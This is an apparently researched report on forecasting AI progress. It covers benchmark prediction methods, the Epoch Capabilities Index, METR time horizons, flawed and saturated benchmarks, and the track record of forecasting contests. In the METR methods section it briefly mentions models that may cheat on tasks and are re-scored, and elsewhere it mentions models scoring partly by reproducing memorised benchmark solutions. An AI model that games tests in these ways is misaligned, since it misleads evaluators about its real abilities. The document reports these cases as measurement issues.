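| Forecast based on | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The task's average score in the training data | 5.5 |
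| S-shaped curve and true future average loss | 3.6 |
| Network with early scores and average losses | 2.8 |
| Network with early scores only | 2.1 |
| Network with early scores and word-level losses | 1.8 |

Early scores on the task itself and a more flexible curve accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement over the S-shaped curve. Adding word-level losses reduced the error by another 0.3 points. Giving the network the average loss made it less accurate than giving it no losses, perhaps because the same average means different things in different families of models.

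This method also works only after a training run has started. Before then, a forecaster has no early scores and would have to rely on smaller models, as Bhagia and colleagues did.

### When a single task is easier to predict

If averaging removes most of the error, a forecast of the average score on many benchmarks should be more accurate than a forecast of the score on any one of them. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using the two-step method to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 30 tasks. The table shows some of the relative errors. The last column gives the errors for forecasts of the loss on the correct answers instead of the usual score.

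| Target | Usual score | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Social IQa | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| TriviaQA | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| MMLU | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| *Average of knowledge tasks* | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| *Average of programming tasks* | 29.5% | 9.7% |
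| *Average of math tasks* | 46.0% | 5.0% |
| *Average of all tasks* | 2.3% | 0.4% |

The paper's main results list 15 single tasks. Their median error for the usual score was 5.3%, more than twice the error for the overall average, but four of the 15 beat the average. So the average was a safer choice than a task picked at random and a worse one than the most predictable tasks. (Heineman and colleagues give TriviaQA and another quiz, Jeopardy, as examples of tasks that are easier to predict than averages. In this set of results, both were slightly harder than the overall average, at 2.5% and 3.5%, though much easier than the math and programming averages.)

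Researchers attribute much of the variation in forecast error between tasks to noise in the target. During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints, and the benchmark score moves up and down from one checkpoint to the next. On ARC-Challenge, the scores of the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters spanned 1.7 points. If this noise has a standard deviation of 2% of the score, even a forecaster who knew the model's underlying level exactly would miss the final score by about 1.6% on average. Across the 30 tasks, the correlation between noise and forecast error was 0.65, so differences in noise account for about 43% of the variance in error.

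Bhagia and colleagues had reported an even stronger link, a correlation of 0.82, between noise in a small model's loss and errors in the second step. But most of that correlation comes from one very noisy task, WinoGrande. Among the other nine tasks, the correlation is only about 0.33. The result from 30 tasks is better evidence, though it isn't independent of the earlier result, because the two papers share several authors and Heineman and colleagues reused the earlier small models.

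The math average was harder to predict than either of the two math tasks the paper lists, and noise doesn't explain this. Small models can hardly do these problems, so their scores show almost no trend to extrapolate. Averaging doesn't help, because all the tasks have the same problem. Predicting the loss on correct answers instead of the score cut the error for the math average from 46% to 5%, since the loss can improve before the model gets any answers right. This change reduced the error on 73% of all the benchmarks, but a forecaster who wants the score must still take the second step of predicting it from the loss.

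Each figure in the table also comes from one forecast of one model. The 0.2% error on AutoBencher could easily be luck.

### A few abilities behind many scores

Earlier researchers were more optimistic about single tasks, partly because they asked an easier question. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large set of tasks contributed by researchers. They trained a neural network on most of the results to predict the rest. Its predictions explained more than 95% of the variance, with a typical error below 5 points out of 100. The network did almost as well on emergent tasks (94%) as on others (95%).

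The network's training data usually included a result from nearly the same setup as the missing one, such as the same model on the same task with one more worked example in the prompt. The network could also learn where a jump happens from other models whose performance had already jumped. When Ye and colleagues withheld every result for certain combinations of model family and task, the share of variance explained fell to 86%. Some of the network's errors were predictions of jumps that didn't happen. Ye and colleagues point out that their tests were mostly interpolation, while forecasting larger models requires extrapolation.

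In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto looked for a small number of abilities that could explain models' scores on standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. Across 77 models, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. The first was close to a general average. The second gave more weight to math and programming, and the third mostly to programming.

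Within each family of models, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, so a single compute law couldn't cover them all, but the components let the researchers combine them. They fitted curves to weaker models and predicted how stronger ones would do on tasks that others had called emergent, with much smaller errors than predictions based on compute. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, where the predictions for the emergent tasks held up well.

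This is good evidence that many scores improve together. It is weaker evidence about future models, because the method predicts one score from a model's scores on other tests, and a forecaster would have to predict those scores too if the model didn't exist yet. The 97% also applies only to abilities that the chosen benchmarks measure. If none of them tests whether a model can run a long project, the three components may not help much in predicting that ability.

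Later work has kept the idea of shared abilities but relaxed its assumptions. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a few underlying abilities while allowing for differences between model families. The 39% result and the studies of noise also led researchers to ask which benchmarks are predictable, under what conditions, and with which measure, instead of whether benchmarks are predictable in general.

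### When an average helps

Lourie and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that researchers comparing model designs often don't need to predict scores. Citing earlier experiments, they say that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size or architecture. A design that reaches each loss with less compute is then better, whatever abilities come with that loss. Average loss is a good target for such comparisons, but not when the training data changes, as in the CoQA example, and developers often change their data between generations of models. Later training stages add uncertainty, because most of the controlled tests described here covered only initial training.

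Averaging over benchmarks helps most when each task has its own noise and all the tasks improve for the same reasons. Adding more tasks doesn't always improve the average. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's subjects by how widely scores differed between models, relative to the noise between checkpoints. The top 16 subjects separated models more reliably than the full exam. Ten of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions ranked among the lowest 20.

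The average score is a poor target for anyone who needs to know about one unusual ability. Suppose a model's score on one of 30 tasks, finding security flaws in software, jumps from 0% to 90% while the other scores stay the same. The average rises by only 3 points, so a forecaster could predict it to within 3 points and still miss the jump. Someone worried about that ability would do better to forecast the task separately. If small models can't yet solve any of it, the forecast could start with their loss on correct answers or with hinted questions.

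## Which measures of AI progress stay stable enough to forecast?

A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score has to assume that the benchmark will still exist in the same form, and still be hard for the best models, when the question resolves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. Measures that combine many tasks last longer, but their scales can shift with updates.

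### Three benchmarks and three broken questions

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard math problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after launch.

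Suppose a question from July 2025 asked whether any model would score at least 90% by the end of 2026. If six of the original 50 problems had wrong official answers, a model that solved every problem correctly would score 88% and the question would resolve "no", whereas on the corrected set it would resolve "yes". The forecaster would have had to predict that the benchmark would be corrected, as well as how much models would improve at mathematics.

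SWE-bench Verified uses 500 problems to test whether models can fix real faults in software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. If those tests accepted only the solution their writers expected, a model that solved every problem in its own way could score as little as 84%. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. A model could therefore score above 84% partly by reproducing expected solutions, so a forecasting question about reaching 90% would partly be about memorization.

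ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the test's organisers, the ARC Prize Foundation, reports two scores for the model. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The question "Will any model score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 this year?" therefore has a different answer depending on the harness. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, but if a question doesn't name a harness, whoever resolves it has to choose one.

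Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, lists what a score depends on besides the model: the benchmark and its version, the prompts and agent software, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date. A forecasting question can specify all of these, but the benchmark can still saturate. A forecaster who wants to follow progress for several years therefore needs a measure that stays usable when its tests are replaced.

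### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = α × (C − D)

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (α) sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. No model has to take every test. If one model took tests 1 and 2, and another took tests 2 and 3, test 2 places both models and all three tests on the same scale.

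The table uses two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.2.

| Model's capability | Benchmark with difficulty 140 | Benchmark with difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 88% |

Between 130 and 150, the first benchmark provides most of the information. By 160 it has almost saturated, but the second has started to rise, so the index can still measure progress.

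The leading ECI score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the leading score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, which starts in September 2024, is 14 points a year. Someone who extended the 15-point trend from GPT-5 would have predicted 166 for September 2026 and missed by one point. This test is easier than a real forecast made at GPT-5's release, because Epoch estimated the trend from data up to December 2025. Individual benchmarks were less stable over roughly the same period. FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost entirely unsolved to no longer useful for measuring progress, and ARC-AGI-3 didn't exist at the start.

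### What a point on the index means

The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so a model at 160 can't be called 7% more capable than one at 150. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling all the differences and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

With a slope of 0.2, each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of success by e⁰·², or 1.22. That raises a score of 50% to 55%, but a score of 95% only to 96%. Equal steps on the index are equal in this statistical sense, but they needn't be equally hard to achieve or equally useful.

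A single capability number also gives little information about performance on work that doesn't resemble the benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead the index. Someone could have forecast both models' ECI scores perfectly and still been wrong about whether Epoch could delegate work to them.

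The scores are calculated jointly, so adding new results can change old scores. Epoch has scored o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another. That difference is small compared with a rise of 15 points a year, but it could decide a forecasting question with a threshold, so the question should specify the edition.

A forecast should also specify whose progress it covers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one developer from the inside. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, which is that on Anthropic's own benchmark index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Epoch's index for the whole field shows no such doubling in speed. Both results can be right, because a company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier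 does, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record to catching up with the leaders.

The measured acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included unreleased models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't investigate much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

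### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a unit that people already understand. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Hire professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the task counts as 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
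2. Run the model six times on each task, have reviewers check any runs in which it may have cheated and re-score them if necessary, and record how often it succeeded.
3. Fit a curve that predicts success from the human time.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

The curve has the same form as Epoch's:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = β × log₂(h/t)

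Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 50% for an hour-long one and 35% for a two-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes. If β were 1, the 50% horizon would be the same but the 80% horizon would be 23 minutes.

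The slope is hard to estimate well because METR's curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks (METR, 2026). A few such failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty of about a factor of two in each direction.

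A model's horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people rather than how long the model can run. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance is an average across tasks, and the odds on a particular task can be very different. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours and always failed on another third. The human times come from people who were new to the problem, so someone familiar with the code would often be much quicker.

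Epoch estimates a test's difficulty from models' scores. METR instead assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

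### Four growth rates from one series

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the first version of its measure, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. It also moved to different testing software. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, but they didn't all move in the same direction:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
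|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The question "Does GPT-5 have a time horizon of more than three hours?" would have resolved "no" in December 2025 and "yes" in February 2026, although the model had not changed. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

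The doubling time also depends on the starting year. It was about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, close to the seven months METR first reported, but 89 days when measured from 2024. Later figures are about four months. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead used 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself*.

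These seemingly small differences compound over time. The next table extends each rate for two years, starting from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Basis | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | 50% horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole series since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 | 255 hours |
| Later readings | 4 months | 6 | 341 hours |
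| Since 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | 1,600 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the forecasts range from under two weeks of work to about 40 weeks. The starting value matters less than the growth rate: METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3, while the choice of growth rate changes the forecast by a factor of 23. As with technology costs, an error in the trend grows with the length of the forecast. Even within the series since 2023, METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time gives two-year forecasts from 124 to 604 hours.

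Fithian's result is a reason to be wary of the 89-day figure. Some models in the series since 2024 had time horizons of only about 5 minutes, so part of the series' rapid growth may come from crossing the range up to half an hour, where progress is easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) were both above that range, at 60 and 320 minutes. That increase over nine months gives a doubling time of about 113 days, which is closer to four months than to three, though it rests on two models with wide margins of error.

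The Epoch index (ECI) yields a similar result. According to Naam, about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.0 to 4.3 months. This suggests that the two measures have been following much the same progress, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the five-point rule came from models that METR had tested.

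### When models outgrow the tasks

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It listed the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR had human completion times for only five of those 31.

Having so few long tasks makes it hard to distinguish between models with long horizons. Under the formula with β = 0.6, a model with a 30-hour horizon would succeed on 59% of 20-hour tasks, and one with a 40-hour horizon on 65%. If the suite had a dozen such tasks, the expected difference would be less than one task, and one faulty task or one bad estimate of how long a task takes a human could hide it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it described its own figures as not robust.

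A question such as "Will METR report a horizon above 100 hours by the end of the year?" could therefore resolve "no" because METR cannot measure a horizon that long or because nobody ran the test. In August, METR's page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a published horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on judgment than on coding. METR's staff didn't consider any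 of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The longer tasks give forecasters back a signal that had almost disappeared, but they also change the measure again. A question written for version 1.1 needs a rule for how it resolves if METR stops updating that version. The open-ended tasks also raise the issue of which kind of work a question covers, since one trend line can't describe both coding and judgment if they improve at different speeds.

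### The same models on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed real tasks from the company's researchers without help. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

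A curve like METR's, drawn through those four success rates, puts the 50% horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, which would mean doubling every year and a half. Agents got much better at the longer tasks, so the curve became flatter, which limited the rise in the 80% horizon. These estimates rest on only four numbers, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of task lengths they cover. Still, the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar on METR's own tasks, and a forecaster who assumed the same of real research could be badly wrong.

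Naam used more of the data and also got about 16 minutes for OpenAI's 80% horizon, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and he puts Google's at about 9 minutes. Extrapolating METR's horizons from ECI scores gives values 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the well-known charts are wrong about real work. His comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be taken to describe everyday work at an AI company. It is weaker evidence about the exact ratios, because the companies estimate task lengths in their own way and their staff know the work far better than METR's contractors know its test tasks.

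METR's horizon is still a usable target for questions about METR's tasks. Because of the gap, though, forecasters can't use it as a direct substitute for a measure of how much research AI can do alone.

### An audit of the public record

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. The data cover 62 AI systems up to August 2026, of which 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

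Predicting time horizons from training compute requires systems with both figures. Compute estimates exist for 43 of the 62 systems and METR horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both. All the systems with horizons are closed models, and companies mostly keep those models' compute secret. None of the closed models released in 2026 has a compute estimate. The gaps depend on what companies disclose, so they shouldn't be treated as random.

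Costa also measured how the scale changed between METR's two versions, using seven models they share. The slope linking the logarithms of the old values to those of the new ones was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon had changed by the same percentage. At 1.206, a tenfold difference between two models on the old version becomes a 16-fold difference on the new one. That alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, which accounts for most of the drop to METR's 131. Joining old and new values into one series would make progress seem to speed up at the join.

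Of the 71 quantitative findings in the record, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon program. These findings share tasks, software and statistical choices, so they can share errors and aren't independent checks. The 73% probably overstates the concentration, because 26 models appear to be counted twice, once for the 50% horizon and once for the 80% horizon. Counting each model once would give 26 of 45, or 58%.

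All these percentages also depend on which systems are in the record. Costa chose them partly because they had the data needed for the original forecast, and lists four known systems that are missing. A different selection, with more open-weight models or more benchmarks from other organisations, could easily change the 73%. The scarcity of compute figures for recent closed models is less likely to depend on the selection, since their developers don't publish those figures.

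The estimate of the changed scale is also uncertain because it rests on seven shared models, which are enough to detect a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, but not much less. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. METR retested 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1, in part because some older ones were no longer available. Organisations that plan to replace a benchmark could keep a set of models from across the old range and run them on both versions. Forecasters could then convert an old threshold to the new scale instead of arguing about which version a question refers to.

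## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Despite the problems with benchmarks, enough questions about AI have resolved since 2021 to check the accuracy of several groups of forecasters. Most groups underestimated the progress of language models, though the size of the error depended a lot on who was forecasting and how the question was worded.

### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. They predicted the record score on each of four benchmarks as of June in every year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. The benchmarks were the MMLU exam, the MATH set of competition problems with free-form answers, a test of recognizing actions in video, and a test of recognizing images altered to fool the model.

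| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Part of the problem was Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution could be. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a separate forecast with no such limit. That forecast implied only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH record would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

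The MATH miss also depended on timing. The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose developers published the result on the day the question resolved. Had they published a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Benchmark records jump when someone publishes a better result, so a forecaster can be right about the trend and still be far off on a particular date.

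Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year in July 2022. By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6% and the MMLU record was 86.4% (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, respectively, so neither surprised him much. Steinhardt judged in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. At one point their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

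He had also published his reasoning, so readers could check each part of his forecast. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH happened, but he had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data. One technique added about ten points to the best MATH score, but it didn't count because it used training data that wasn't allowed in the contest.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then AI experts, then two groups of superforecasters. He acknowledged that two benchmarks are a very small sample, and they are certainly too few to show that anyone was well calibrated. His ranking of the AI experts above the superforecasters was also provisional, because those two groups came from a tournament that asked about 2024, and he had to compare their forecasts with Metaculus's latest expectations instead of the results.

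### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

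| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, which supports Steinhardt's provisional ranking, but some experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time to adjust their forecasts. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH record was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved.

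The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were more accurate only on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

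Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend forecast. The institute explains that simple rules are hard to beat on many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast with a good average score can still miss one of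 the most important developments in the set. The no-change forecast would have missed the Olympiad result, because no AI had reached gold-medal level in 2022.

The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would help to identify whose views on existential risk deserved more trust. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was significant. A connection could still exist, because a score based on at most 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which weakens the measured correlation. If lasting skill accounted for 10% of the variance in scores and had a true correlation of 0.4 with beliefs about risk, the measured correlation would be 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13, which a study with 169 people could easily miss. So far, neither people who think AI will probably cause a catastrophe nor skeptics can point to a better short-run record in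 this tournament.

### A survey about 2025

A later survey of people who followed AI closely produced more accurate forecasts. Around the end of 2024, the project AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025.

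| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

Before many respondents answered, OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to about 72%, so the FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than the jump from 2% suggests. On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would draw attention to the dangers of their models, so they were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what models could do.

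SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held the score down, citing estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems had errors. OpenAI's later audit makes this conclusion less certain, because it found faulty tests that could have limited some models' scores to about 84%. The forecast of 88% may have been too high partly because the benchmark was more flawed than its users believed.

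Forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks were less accurate. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that it would raise this rating from "medium" to "high", which it did. A question about persuasion never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

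The largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI data from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion from the better starting figure. The out-of-date figure therefore accounts for about half of the error on a logarithmic scale, much as one did in the forecasts of American hotel sales. The other half came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose by a factor of 4.8.

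### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and superforecasters about AI every month, along with members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents this as a way to map what these groups believe and why. The institute plans to run the panel for three years so it can compare forecasts with results and see how opinions change.

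In November and December 2025, panelists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two correct answers. If a model has a true success rate of 33%, its score on 15 problems has a standard deviation of about 12 points. The benchmark also gets new problems over time, and the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if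 later scores are lower. Because a lucky high score counts permanently and an unlucky low one doesn't, forecasters should have predicted a score above the best model's typical performance. The experts probably underestimated progress, but by less than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

The second forecast was of the longest 80% time horizon METR would have measured by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). This was already above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of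 the year left.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is what METR first reported for its 50% horizon. At the more recent doubling time of about four months, the same starting point would have given a forecast of 6.4 hours. The median expert may not have made such a calculation, but the forecast looks like an extrapolation of the older, slower trend. The superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group, at least on this measure. They expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

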